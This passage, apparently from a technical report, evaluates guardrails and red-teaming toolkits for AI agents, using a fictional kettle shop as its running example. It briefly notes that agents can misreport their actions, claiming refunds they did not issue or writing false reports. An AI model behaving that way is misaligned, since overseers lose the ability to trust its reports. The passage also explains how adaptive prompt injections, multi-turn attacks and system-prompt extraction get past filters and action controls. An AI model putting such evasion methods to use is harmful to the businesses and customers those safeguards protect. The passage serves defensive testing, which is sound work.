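Wu and colleagues also tested the guards on reasoning traces, the steps that some models write out before answering. A trace can contain dangerous detail even when the final answer is a refusal, which matters to any company that displays or stores traces. Most guards did worse on them. Qwen3Guard-8B fell to 75.7% and Llama Guard 4 to 50.7%, while the best, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 84.3%. When Wu and colleagues had the guards identify the passage that justified a verdict, even the best guard's overlap with the marked evidence was below 15%. Staff who review flagged messages therefore can't rely on the guard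 to show them what is wrong.

TRACE's prompts come from two public collections, so some guardrails may have been trained on them. Most of the labels come from a vote among three language models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus. Alibaba also makes Qwen3Guard, and models from the same company may apply similar standards for what counts as unsafe.

### Cloud services and other languages

Hosted guardrails are harder to test than downloadable models. Young left out the hosted ones because their terms of service restrict attacks on them. Two consultancies have published comparisons but disagree about which service is best.

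*Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026), from the engineering firm ML6, tested four guardrail services on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, with each service at or near its default settings. ML6 modelled the prompts on business use and assembled them with help from Dutch-speaking engineers. Most were either security attacks, such as prompt injections, or harmless messages, and 37% of all the prompts were harmful.

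| Service | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 84.5% |
| Google Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 80.2% |
| Azure Content Safety with Prompt Shields | 63.8% | 10.9% | 70.0% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 45.3% |

Cisco's and Google's guardrails caught almost the same share of attacks, but Google's wrongly flagged nearly twice as many harmless prompts. Amazon's missed two-thirds of the attacks. Cisco's product came first, and Sendín's biography on the ML6 site lists industry collaboration with Cisco. This connection doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want a second test.

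*Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, tested cloud services and open-source tools on their default settings, using a public set of prompts, a third of them malicious. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's services all had F1 scores above 80%. Amazon's service, the weakest detector in ML6's test, blocked the largest share of malicious prompts in Wavestone's. Microsoft's service wrongly flagged 10.9% of ML6's harmless prompts but none of Wavestone's.

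The reversal may be due to language, or to differences in the attacks, settings or product versions. Wavestone doesn't name its dataset or give its size, so nobody can repeat the test to narrow down the cause. For a Dutch company, ML6's figures are a better guide than Wavestone's, and testing the guardrails on its own customers' messages would be better still.

Two open-source tools in Wavestone's test, Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails, flagged every prompt, and LLM Guard flagged none. The first two are programmable libraries, so their results mostly reflect how they behave before being configured.

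Wavestone also ran automated attacks from the red-teaming toolkit Promptfoo and reported that the three cloud services blocked 95% to 97% of them. The test set-up had a language model behind the input filter, and Wavestone doesn't say how many attacks that model would have refused anyway. A filter can block far fewer attacks than the whole system does. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that one text guard produced only 41% to 45% of a protected system's refusals when it read the attacks as sent.

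Some guards do worse outside English, and others do better. In TRACE, Llama Guard 4's F1 on prompts dropped from 69.1% in English to 57.4% in Chinese, while Qwen3Guard-8B's rose from 87.3% to 92.3%. Tests built around local usage can expose much larger gaps. In *Lost in Localization* (2025), Llama Guard 3's scores on different parts of a multilingual test ranged from 1.2 to 68.6 out of 100. Some errors come from single words. Sendín points out that an English filter may treat "hoe", the Dutch word for "how", as an insult.

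### Harmless prompts that guards block

Chang and colleagues measured false positives on 1,000 harmless prompts. These were mostly everyday instructions written by ChatGPT, with 100 role-play versions added because honest users role-play too. The detection rates come from more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts.

| Guard | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent (their own system) | 93.9% | 1.6% |
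| Llama Guard 4 | 72.0% | 0.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 53.5% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.6% | 2.2% |

OpenAI's moderation service did worst on both measures, though it is designed to detect offensive content rather than jailbreaks. GuardrailAgent led in detection but raised 16 false alarms, compared with one for Llama Guard 4. It was also slow, taking an average of 6.8 seconds to check an input.

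Harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, are a harder test than everyday instructions. Wang and colleagues found that one version of SelfDefend wrongly flagged 22.1% of a set of these prompts. WildGuard flagged more than 10% when given only the prompt, but less than 5% when also given the model's answer. The answer helps because a prompt that sounds harmful often gets a harmless reply.

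Some of these errors occur because a harmless prompt contains words typical of prompt injections. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one such trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%. The samples are small, at about 113 prompts for each number of trigger words, and the paper proposes a guard of its own.

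A guardrail's false positive rate depends heavily on the prompts, as results for Qwen3Guard show. In Young's test, the 8B version wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless prompts, most of them ordinary conversations. It blocked none of the mathematics, coding and other benchmark tasks in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026). Two Qwen3Guard models of similar or smaller size and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, according to *Exstill* (2026), whose developers make a competing guard.

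A general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge blocked between 17% and 54% of the benchmark's harmless tasks, depending on the type of task. Bassani and Sanchez had found a general-purpose model competitive at classifying harmful content, but a company that used one as a guard because of that result could still block half of its programmers' questions.

### A million requests a day

Most alarms are false when attacks are rare, as with the shop's weekly emails, and a busy service gets far more alarms. Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 0.1% are attacks. Suppose also that its guardrail detects 85% of attacks, close to Cisco's and Google's rates in Dutch, and wrongly flags 1.6% of harmless requests, the same false positive rate as GuardrailAgent's.

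- Of 1,000 attacks, the guardrail flags 850 and misses 150.
- Of 999,000 harmless requests, it flags 15,984.
- Of 16,834 alarms in total, 850 are real, which is about 5%.

If *p* is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Published precision figures overstate the share of alarms that would be real in ordinary use, because test sets contain so many attacks. In ML6's test, 37% of the prompts were harmful and Cisco's precision was 84.7%. If its error rates stayed the same and only 0.1% of requests were attacks, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. ML6 deliberately included ambiguous messages, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, but precision would still be far below 84.7%.

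If the company in the example blocks every flagged request, it turns away about 19 legitimate requests for each attack it stops. That may be tolerable if users only have to rephrase a question, but it is much worse if a customer can't report a stolen card.

Having a person review every alarm avoids wrongful refusals, but at two minutes each, 16,834 alarms a day would take about 561 hours, or 70 people working eight-hour shifts. Nineteen out of 20 messages they read would be harmless, which makes it easy to approve a harmful one by mistake.

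Review becomes practical when staff check only the riskiest flagged requests. If one flagged request in 50 would move money, and staff check only those, they have about 337 cases a day, or 11 hours of work. The company could log the other flagged requests or ask the users who made them to confirm what they want.

Lowering the false positive rate would help more than raising the detection rate. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 5% to 6%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085%, or fewer than one harmless request in 1,000. Llama Guard 4 came close in Chang and colleagues' test, with one false alarm in 1,000 prompts. But one error in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.56%. Given Llama Guard 4's detection rate of 72%, about 42% of its alarms would be real at the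 measured false positive rate, and about 11% at the top of that range.

A company can get a better estimate of the false positive rate by running the guardrail on its own traffic for a week without blocking anything and counting the flags. Because nearly all requests are harmless, the share flagged will be close to the false positive rate. In the example, the share flagged is 1.68% and the true false positive rate is 1.6%. The count doesn't measure the detection rate, because attacks that the guardrail misses are unflagged in the log, just like harmless requests.

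## Do guardrails hold up when attackers adapt?

A fixed test covers only attacks written in advance. But if the shop's guardrail blocks an attacker's email, the attacker can reword it, send it again and build on whichever version gets furthest. An adaptive test reproduces this by having a person or program attack the protected system and revise the attack after each result, until it works or the budget runs out.

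A fixed test measures the average success rate of the attacks on its list, while in an adaptive test the attacker searches for the best attack in each case. Suppose a guardrail blocks 99 of 100 wordings of a fraudulent refund request. The ASR over all 100 is 1%, but an attacker who finds the wording that works can use it every time. Adaptive tests therefore come closer to the worst case, but they may not reach it, because a low ASR only shows that this attacker rarely succeeded with this budget.

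Attackers can succeed far more often just by trying repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, where the ASR of indirect prompt injections was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Repetition helped less than it would have if the attempts were independent, in which case the ASR would have reached 99% by the hundredth. Even so, a buyer who had seen only the single-attempt figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

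### The gap between fixed and adaptive results

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past three of four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Researchers who build defences have since measured the gap themselves. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on an agent running Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, office and travel tasks in which some of the material the agent reads contains injected instructions.

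The highest attack success rate (ASR) against each defence averaged 21.7% with five fixed attacks and 41.8% with six adaptive ones.

| Defence | How it works | Highest ASR, fixed attacks | Highest ASR, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Guard | Small text classifier | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | Small text classifier | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| DataSentinel | Hidden test of whether a text disrupts a model | 33.6% | 50.0% |
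| MELON | Second, hidden run to compare tool calls | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Sandwiching | Puts reminders around untrusted text | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | Retrained model | 4.5% | 25.0% |

Sandwiching did much better than PIGuard under adaptive attack, but a buyer who relied on the results for fixed attacks would have chosen PIGuard, which led by a wide margin. Across all six adaptive attacks, the average attack success rate was 33.8% with PIGuard, slightly higher than the 32.1% for an agent with no defence.

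Some of the gap comes from the choice of cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40, which they picked because the undefended agent was already vulnerable to them. The undefended agent's worst-case result rose by 11 points between the two sets, so harder cases and better attacks together can produce a rise of that size without any guardrail failing. PIGuard's rose by 44 points. For a result of 50% on 40 cases, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, too small to explain that rise. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 11.5 points.

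He et al. tested their own defence, another retrained model, and every adaptive attack succeeded less than 10% of the time on both models. This suggests that training can help, but nobody outside the team has yet attacked the defence in the same way.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed and adaptive attacks on the same 389 cases. The adaptive attacker was a language model that rewrote each injection over six rounds, knowing only how often earlier versions had succeeded. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, adaptation raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28.0%. The rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI's detector, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a language model that removes injected instructions. With no defence, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases, so all three filters still stopped a good share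 of the attacks.

The underlying model matters as much as the filter. With PIGuard protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks succeeded in only 4.6% of cases. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases without any defence, so any filter would have scored well on that test. With the more capable DeepSeek-v4-Pro, adaptive attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases despite PIGuard, a higher rate than the fixed attack's without a filter.

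Filters also did worse when the user's request was vague. On GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks beat PIGuard in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the pattern suggests a greater risk for a shop whose agent takes most of its instructions from incoming emails.

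### Why one output check held

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compares nine configurations of a chatbot, one of them with no defence. The chatbot held three secrets, including a database access ID. An adaptive attacker tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds.

Five of the configurations used a single defence that either screened the user's messages or relied on the chatbot to follow security instructions, and all five eventually leaked nearly everything. The input screen, which combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier, failed first, in round 39. The longest-lasting defence placed security rules at both ends of the prompt and failed in round 277. Its worst leak in the first 25 rounds was a few words of its instructions, so a short test would have made it look secure.

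The check that worked used ordinary code to compare each reply with the chatbot's confidential prompt and block any reply that repeated part of it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or with all the other defences. Deep and colleagues describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in total, so 15,000 may be the number for each of the two configurations.

A text comparison catches every match, however the attacker words the prompt. The task was also unusually easy because the developers knew exactly which strings must not appear. The check only had to look for the password itself, rather than recognize the many ways of asking for it.

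The perfect score partly reflects how Deep and colleagues counted leaks. They searched replies for exact matches, much as the filter did, so a reply that reworded or encoded a secret could have passed the filter and counted as safe. They acknowledge this. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and their paper recommends the company's product.

Most harms can't be caught by searching for a list of forbidden strings. The shop could search outgoing replies for its own passwords and access keys, although it would be better to keep them out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues advise. It couldn't list every false statement about its returns policy or every insult that might embarrass it. Refunds are easier to check, because code can compare the account number with the order record.

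### Do action-level controls hold?

Narisetty and colleagues argue that judging action-level controls such as Progent and CaMeL by fixed attacks repeats the mistake that made text filters look strong. They set out a protocol for adaptive tests and ran a version of it on Progent three times, using an agent with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The adaptive attack targeted the language model that drafts Progent's rules.

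Without Progent, the average attack success rate was 25.8%. With Progent, it was 4.2% under the standard attack and 2.6% under the adaptive one. These averages include a set of office tasks in which no attack succeeded even without a defence. On the banking and messaging tasks alone, the average was about 39% without Progent, and with it about 6% under the standard attack and 4% under the adaptive one.

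A better attack would not normally succeed less often, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that theirs was weak. The wording meant to influence the rule-drafting model probably also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions. They wrote the attack by hand to target Progent but didn't revise it in response to failures, so this was a mild form of adaptive testing. They also build security tools of this type. The protection reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

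Ma and colleagues tested Progent harder, using attacks that evolved. On GPT-4o-mini, these succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent and 28.0% against PIGuard. The true figure for Progent may be higher, because they developed the attacks with Progent using a cheaper model to draft its rules than in the final test. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed.

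How much Progent interfered with ordinary work depended heavily on the tasks. On AgentDojo, it lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents protected by Progent completed fewer than 7% of tasks, compared with 47% and 37% for two undefended models. A low ASR on AgentDyn is therefore poor evidence of security, because the agent could do very little for either users or attackers.

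How carefully developers write the rules matters too. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, checked 33 variants of harmful tool calls against four controls:

| Control | Harmful variants allowed, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on the details of each call | 18 |
| Stricter checks on those details | 6 |
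| Permissions limited to the current task | 1 |

The simple and strict checks performed almost identically against fixed attacks on agents using two small Qwen models. The simple check let through 10% of attacks on one model and 21% on the other, while the strict check let through 9% and 22%. The fixed attacks did not reveal the threefold difference between the checks that appeared when the harmful calls varied.

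In the same runs, a list of permitted tools let through 42% and 67% of attacks, while task-limited permissions let through 1.3% and 7.7%. All 14 attacks that beat the task-limited permissions involved one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and wrote a false one. The control could check that the agent was writing the right file, but not whether the contents were true. The low figures are partly a result of the study's design, because the permissions matched the researchers' own definition of an authorised action. Aljumaily and colleagues also report results for adaptive attackers, but these come from a simulation with assumed success rates.

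### Do the layers multiply?

A common answer to weak filters is to use several. If two filters each miss 15% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply 0.15 by 0.15 and conclude that only 2.25% will get past both. That is correct only if the filters' errors are independent. The general rule is

share missed by both = share missed by A × share of those that B also misses

If filter A misses 15% of attacks and filter B misses half of those, 7.5% get through both. If B misses all of the attacks that A misses, 15% get through and B adds nothing. Filters are likely to miss some of the same attacks when developers train them on the same public collections. An adaptive attacker increases this overlap by keeping only the attacks that pass both filters, so filters that fail independently on a fixed list may not do so in use.

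Adding a second filter also increases false alarms. Two filters that each wrongly flag 1.6% of harmless requests would together flag about 3.2% if their errors were independent. The company with a million requests a day would then have about 31,700 false alarms a day instead of 16,000.

Combining defences can still help. Deep and colleagues also tested all their defences except the output check together. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret was worth 0.30, so the combination leaked fragments of the prompt but no complete secret. Each of these defences had failed badly alone. This was a single run with the same exact-match scoring.

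Combining different kinds of control makes more sense than adding a second filter of the same kind. When Aljumaily and colleagues added text marking and a detector to the task-limited permissions, none of the 156 fixed attacks succeeded on either model. The larger model completed no fewer ordinary tasks, but the smaller model's completion rate fell from 71% under the permissions alone to 44%.

The kettle shop's text filter and account check fail for different reasons. A politely worded instruction may get past the filter, but the account number will still be wrong, which the account check can detect. The filter is the shop's only defense against attacks that change just the agent's reply.

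### What a filter is still worth

Many attackers don't adapt, and filters stop a lot of them. In He and colleagues' test, PIGuard reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%. Somebody who copies a well-known attack from a website and tries it once will probably fail. A small classifier also takes little computing power to run.

The larger drawback may be that the agent finishes fewer ordinary tasks. In tests by Ma et al., PIGuard and ProtectAI's detector deleted harmless text that the agent needed, so the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell by a quarter to a half. He et al. found no such drop for PIGuard on Qwen3-4B, so a shop would have to test this on its own emails.

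Adapting an attack can take many attempts. Tests by He and colleagues allowed up to 260 per case, and the first defence to fail in Deep and colleagues' test lasted for about 390 messages. A shop that suspends a sender after a few flagged emails would cut off much of the feedback that these attacks depend on.

But adaptation no longer takes much skill. Ma and colleagues' attacker needed only a rented language model and a count of its successes, and after two rounds it was already beating PIGuard in 26% of cases. A filter can stop some crude attacks from reaching the shop's agent, but the shop shouldn't rely on it when deciding how much the agent may refund without approval.

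## What does a red-teaming toolkit do when it runs?

A red-teaming toolkit repeats a short loop. It sends a hostile message to the system under test, records the reply, decides whether the attack worked and moves on to the next message. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) names three roles in the loop: the target, a model that writes the attacks, and a grader, which most researchers call a judge, that decides whether each attack succeeded. The attacker and the judge don't have to be language models, since a stored list of prompts can supply the attacks and a keyword search can judge the replies. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, found this structure in all four toolkits they compared.

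### Describing the target and choosing the failures

The kettle shop's developers first connect the toolkit to the test copy of their agent. garak can test anything that takes text and returns text, even a program with no language model (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, *garak*, 2024). Confident AI's DeepTeam needs a short Python function that passes each attack to the agent and returns the reply. Microsoft's PyRIT can also operate a website through an automated browser, so it can test the page that customers use.

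Promptfoo uses a written "purpose" to guide the model that writes the attacks, according to its *Red team Configuration*. For the kettle shop, this description might specify that the agent answers customers' emails, may look up only the sender's own orders and may refund no more than the customer paid. DeepTeam works without a description. Confident AI argues in *The LLM Red Teaming Framework* that malicious users won't supply one either, but anyone who emails a kettle shop already knows that it sells kettles and gives refunds. The judge needs a description too, because without the shop's 30-day returns policy it can't identify a promise of 60 days as a failure.

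The developers then choose which failures to test for. Promptfoo's catalogue runs from hate speech to unauthorised data access, and a custom option generates attacks on any policy that the user writes down. The shop picks three failures:

- The agent agrees to a refund that the policy forbids.
- The agent discloses another customer's details.
- The agent promises something that the returns policy doesn't allow.

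By default, Promptfoo generates five tests for each type of failure. The shop sets the number to 100.

### Writing and sending the attacks

Some attacks come from a stored list, and a language model writes others during the scan. Stored attacks are cheaper, and the shop can repeat exactly the same scan after changing its agent, but the developers of its guardrail may have trained it on the same lists. Generated attacks can mention kettles, couriers and order numbers, but a second scan will use different wordings unless the shop saves the first set.

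Most toolkits can also create more prompts by paraphrasing, translating or encoding the ones they have. Twenty basic attacks in five versions each make 100 attempts, but the attempts aren't independent, because an agent that resists one attack will often resist its paraphrases.

In a single-turn attack, the toolkit sends one message and judges the reply. In a multi-turn attack, a model reads each reply and writes the next message until the judge reports a success or the conversation reaches a limit. A multi-turn scan is therefore adaptive, and it may count a conversation of ten messages as one attempt.

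### Judging and counting

A judge written in ordinary code looks for something specific in the reply. One of garak's judges, for example, checks a public index to see whether a recommended software package exists. Such checks are fast and consistent, but they catch only failures their developers anticipated. A language-model judge compares the reply with a description of the failure and often explains its verdict. It can recognise a refund promise in any wording, but it can be wrong, and *When Scanners Lie* (2026) documents widespread disagreement between judges scoring garak's attacks.

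The toolkit then calculates the attack success rate:

ASR = attempts judged successful ÷ attempts completed and judged

The denominator of the attack success rate (ASR) leaves out attempts that never reached the agent. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of four toolkits, points out that a timeout doesn't show that the agent resisted. If 20 of 100 attempts time out and eight of the other 80 succeed, the ASR is 10%. Counting the timeouts as failed attacks would lower it to 8%.

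Some toolkits report how often attacks fail, rather than an ASR. garak prints the number of acceptable replies followed by the total, so 840/840 means that no attack worked, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. garak also marks a result as a failure if even one reply was bad. DeepTeam gives the share of tests passed, so 95% is a good result there but would be a very bad ASR.

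### How garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo differ

garak is the closest of the three to a traditional security scanner. Its library holds more than 190 probes, each aimed at one kind of weakness, and each probe specifies which detectors should check the replies. By default, garak runs every active probe and collects five replies to each prompt, so 100 attempts cover only 20 prompts. The repetition is useful because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The library suits a shop that wants to know whether a new model resists well-known attacks. But its general-purpose prompts contain nothing about the shop's refund policy, so a full scan would test the model more than the shop's application.

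Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that following a set plan can make a test brittle. They therefore included a probe in which a second model, trained on conversations that had led models to fail, converses with the target and adapts to its replies. NVIDIA now lists adaptive probes as a standard part of garak, along with a module for agents. In *Promptfoo vs Garak*, Webster describes garak as a mostly static library that focuses on single replies, but this description is out of date. Webster co-founded Promptfoo, so he also had an interest in the comparison.

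PyRIT is a set of parts for people who design their own attacks. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six:

- Targets send text, images or audio to a system and collect the reply.
- Datasets hold prompts and templates.
- Converters rewrite a prompt, for instance by translating it.
- Scorers judge replies as true or false, on a scale or by category.
- Memory stores every exchange, including each prompt before and after conversion.
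- Orchestrators combine the other parts into an attack.

To test the shop's agent, a tester writes an objective, such as getting the agent to approve a refund outside the policy. An attacking model writes an opening message, a converter may alter it, and the target component sends it to the agent. A scorer checks the reply. If the attack failed, the attacking model uses the stored conversation to write another message. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated this loop on Gandalf, an online game with ten levels in which a chatbot guards a password. PyRIT extracted the passwords for levels one to four.

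PyRIT has changed since then. Version 1.0, released in July 2026, renamed several core concepts and dropped support for older scripts, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page shows that the toolkit now includes a ready-made command-line scanner and a graphical interface. Rubinlake still considers it a tool for specialists, because choosing objectives and scorers takes security expertise. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's specialists have used PyRIT to move from fully manual testing to testing with automated help, and that testing at scale helps them estimate how likely a failure is.

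Promptfoo tailors its tests to the application. Its plugins generate attacks for each type of failure, and its strategies determine how those attacks are delivered, from simple encodings to long conversations, according to Promptfoo's *Architecture*. Webster gives the example of an HR chatbot, where someone might pose as the chief executive and ask for former employees' records. The client program requests its attacks from Promptfoo's cloud service, so a shop that keeps its refund rules confidential should check what the program sends there.

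By default, OpenAI's gpt-5 writes the attacks and judges the replies. Users can replace it in either role, and Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications* explains this for the judge. The shop can also give the judge written guidance, for example to accept sympathy for a late customer but fail a reply that offers a refund.

These defaults matter more now that OpenAI owns Promptfoo. OpenAI announced the purchase in March 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). If the shop's agent runs on an OpenAI model, one company now supplies the agent's model, the toolkit, the attacks and the judge. Outsiders can at least inspect the toolkit's open-source code. OpenAI also offers large companies a managed red-teaming service, according to its *Red teaming*.

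Giskard and Dreadnode automate more of the test-writing. According to its documentation, Giskard generates tests from a description of the agent and returns them as an ordinary test suite that developers can filter and rerun. Dreadnode's users type a goal in plain language, and an agent selects the attacks, writes the code for the scan and runs it. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers say in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) that this cuts weeks of work to hours, though all three work for Dreadnode.

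| Toolkit | Target | Attack source | Judge | Licence | Owner | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Models and applications that return text | Stored library, plus adaptive probes | Mostly code and small classifiers | Apache 2.0 | NVIDIA | 0.18.0 |
| PyRIT | Models, web services and websites | Stored prompts and model-written attacks | Code, classifiers or a language model | MIT | Microsoft | 1.2.1 |
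| Promptfoo | Models, web services and websites | Mostly model-written, from a description | Mostly a language model | MIT | OpenAI | 0.122.2 |
| DeepTeam | Anything a Python function can call | Model-written | Language model | Apache 2.0 | Confident AI | 1.0.9 |
| Giskard | Models, agents and multi-step applications | Model-written, from a description | Language model and built-in checks | Apache 2.0 | Giskard | Library 3; scanner 1.0.0b2 (beta) |
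| Dreadnode | Language models, agents and older systems such as image classifiers | An agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods | More than 130 scorers | Open-source toolkit; the agent needs access to Dreadnode's platform | Dreadnode, which CrowdStrike has agreed to buy | 2.0.46 |

The Promptfoo and Dreadnode versions are those Zhou and colleagues tested, and newer releases may exist. Giskard is partway through a rewrite. The company announced version 3 in April 2026, but dev.co's July listing, *giskard-oss*, still showed 2.19.2 as the latest release.

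### The shop's finished report

The shop runs its 300 attempts, half as single messages and half as conversations of up to ten turns. These results are made up.

| Failure | Attempts | Completed | Judged successful | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refund | 100 | 96 | 6 | 6.3% |
| Another customer's details | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Promise outside the policy | 100 | 98 | 21 | 21.4% |
| All | 300 | 294 | 29 | 9.9% |

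The overall ASR depends on how many times the shop tried to cause each kind of failure. If it had made twice as many attempts to obtain a false promise, and the same share had succeeded, the overall ASR would have been 12.8% with no change in the agent.

One of the 48 single-message refund attacks worked, compared with five of the 48 that used a conversation. With only six successes, the difference could be due to chance, but it would be worth testing whether the agent should hand long arguments about refunds to staff.

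The report then lists each successful attack with the reply, the judge's reasoning and a severity rating. Dreadnode bases severity on the category of failure and on how fully the reply complied, scored from 0 to 1. Neither factor reflects the amount of money involved, so a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund could receive the same rating. The shop's staff would need to reclassify such findings, which Dreadnode allows.

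The developers might start with the two disclosures because they could harm customers, even though their ASR is the lowest in the table. If the order lookup accepts any order number, the developers can change its code to return only the sender's own orders. They then rerun the 29 successful attacks. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the documentation for a similar tool, recommends keeping such cases as a permanent test. Because those cases stay the same, the shop also needs another scan with new attacks.

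### What a scan can reach

A scan covers the messages the toolkit can send and the replies it gets back. This is often enough to detect abuse, false promises and leaked instructions, because these failures occur in the reply itself.

An agent's replies are weaker evidence about its actions. The agent may write that it issued a refund when the refund function rejected the request, or it may issue one without mentioning it. Zhou and colleagues therefore check outcomes with an oracle, which examines the application's records. The shop could do the same by comparing every reported success with the test system's refund log.

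To test how an agent handles instructions hidden in documents, the toolkit has to plant the text, and then something has to make the agent read it. PyRIT can plant the text because its targets can include an email or a web page. Promptfoo's standard test for indirect injection instead inserts the instructions into a variable in the prompt. This tests how the model responds to them, but it may bypass the shop's PDF tool and any guardrail on that tool's output.

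A scan usually can't inspect stored state, so it can miss an attack that leaves a false note in the agent's memory or alters an order record without changing the reply. Permissions are also hard to test from outside. If the agent refuses to refund a stranger's order, the scan can't show whether the refund function would have blocked the payment anyway.

Promptfoo offers tests for access control, memory poisoning and leaks between sessions. But to recognise a leak of another customer's address, the judge needs a record of whose address it is, so the shop must set up at least two test customers with known details. Even then, a test copy with made-up orders won't reveal a mistake in the real database's access rules.

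Most scans also miss problems that develop over weeks. A false memory might affect refunds only after a month, or staff might edit the returns policy in small steps until the agent's answers contradict the website. Zhou and colleagues restored each application to a clean state before every attempt, which makes the attempts comparable but removes any damage that would build up from one attack to the next.

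If no attack succeeds during a scan, the agent may have resisted, or the toolkit may never have reached the weakness. The second explanation is plausible because none of the four toolkits Zhou and colleagues tested caused a confirmed violation in much more than a quarter of its runs.

### What a ticked risk category means

Many toolkits sort their results by the categories in published lists of risks. One of the best known is the Top 10 for LLM applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. The list's categories include prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving an agent more power than its task needs.

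The toolkit's developers do this mapping by tagging each test with the categories it relates to, and the software groups the results by tag. garak's users can choose to run only the tests with a particular OWASP tag, or group a report under a different list. Promptfoo includes every list it supports unless the user selects specific ones. Its options include NIST's AI risk framework, the EU AI Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

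The choice of vulnerability list can change the headline figures. Under OWASP, the shop's refunds might count as excessive agency (ASR 6.3%), its disclosures as sensitive information disclosure (2.0%) and its false promises as misinformation (21.4%). If the toolkit instead tagged every attack as prompt injection, the same scan would produce a single category with an ASR of 9.9%. Derczynski and colleagues warn of this effect and advise choosing a list that suits the application.

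A ticked category means only that the toolkit ran some tests with that label and, in some reports, that the agent passed them. There may be very few tests: Promptfoo's default is five for each type of failure. If each attack has an independent 5% chance of success, the agent will pass all five tests 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Five passes are statistically compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 45%. After 100 passes, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

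Confident AI advertises coverage of OWASP's lists for language models and agents "out of the box", and tells customers that a reachable endpoint is enough. But one of the ten risks for language models is the supply chain, meaning the sources of a company's models, data and software components. Hostile emails to the shop's agent will reveal very little about those sources. A tick beside the GDPR is even weaker evidence of compliance, because the law also requires a legal basis for holding customers' data, which no message to the agent can test.

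## Can the score from a red-teaming scan be trusted?

The shop's scan reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.9% because a judge counted 29 of 294 attempts as successful. Another judge could score the same replies and produce a different figure. Anyone who relies on an ASR therefore needs to know how often the judge is wrong, and whether it tends to overcount or undercount successful attacks.

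### Two judges, the same replies

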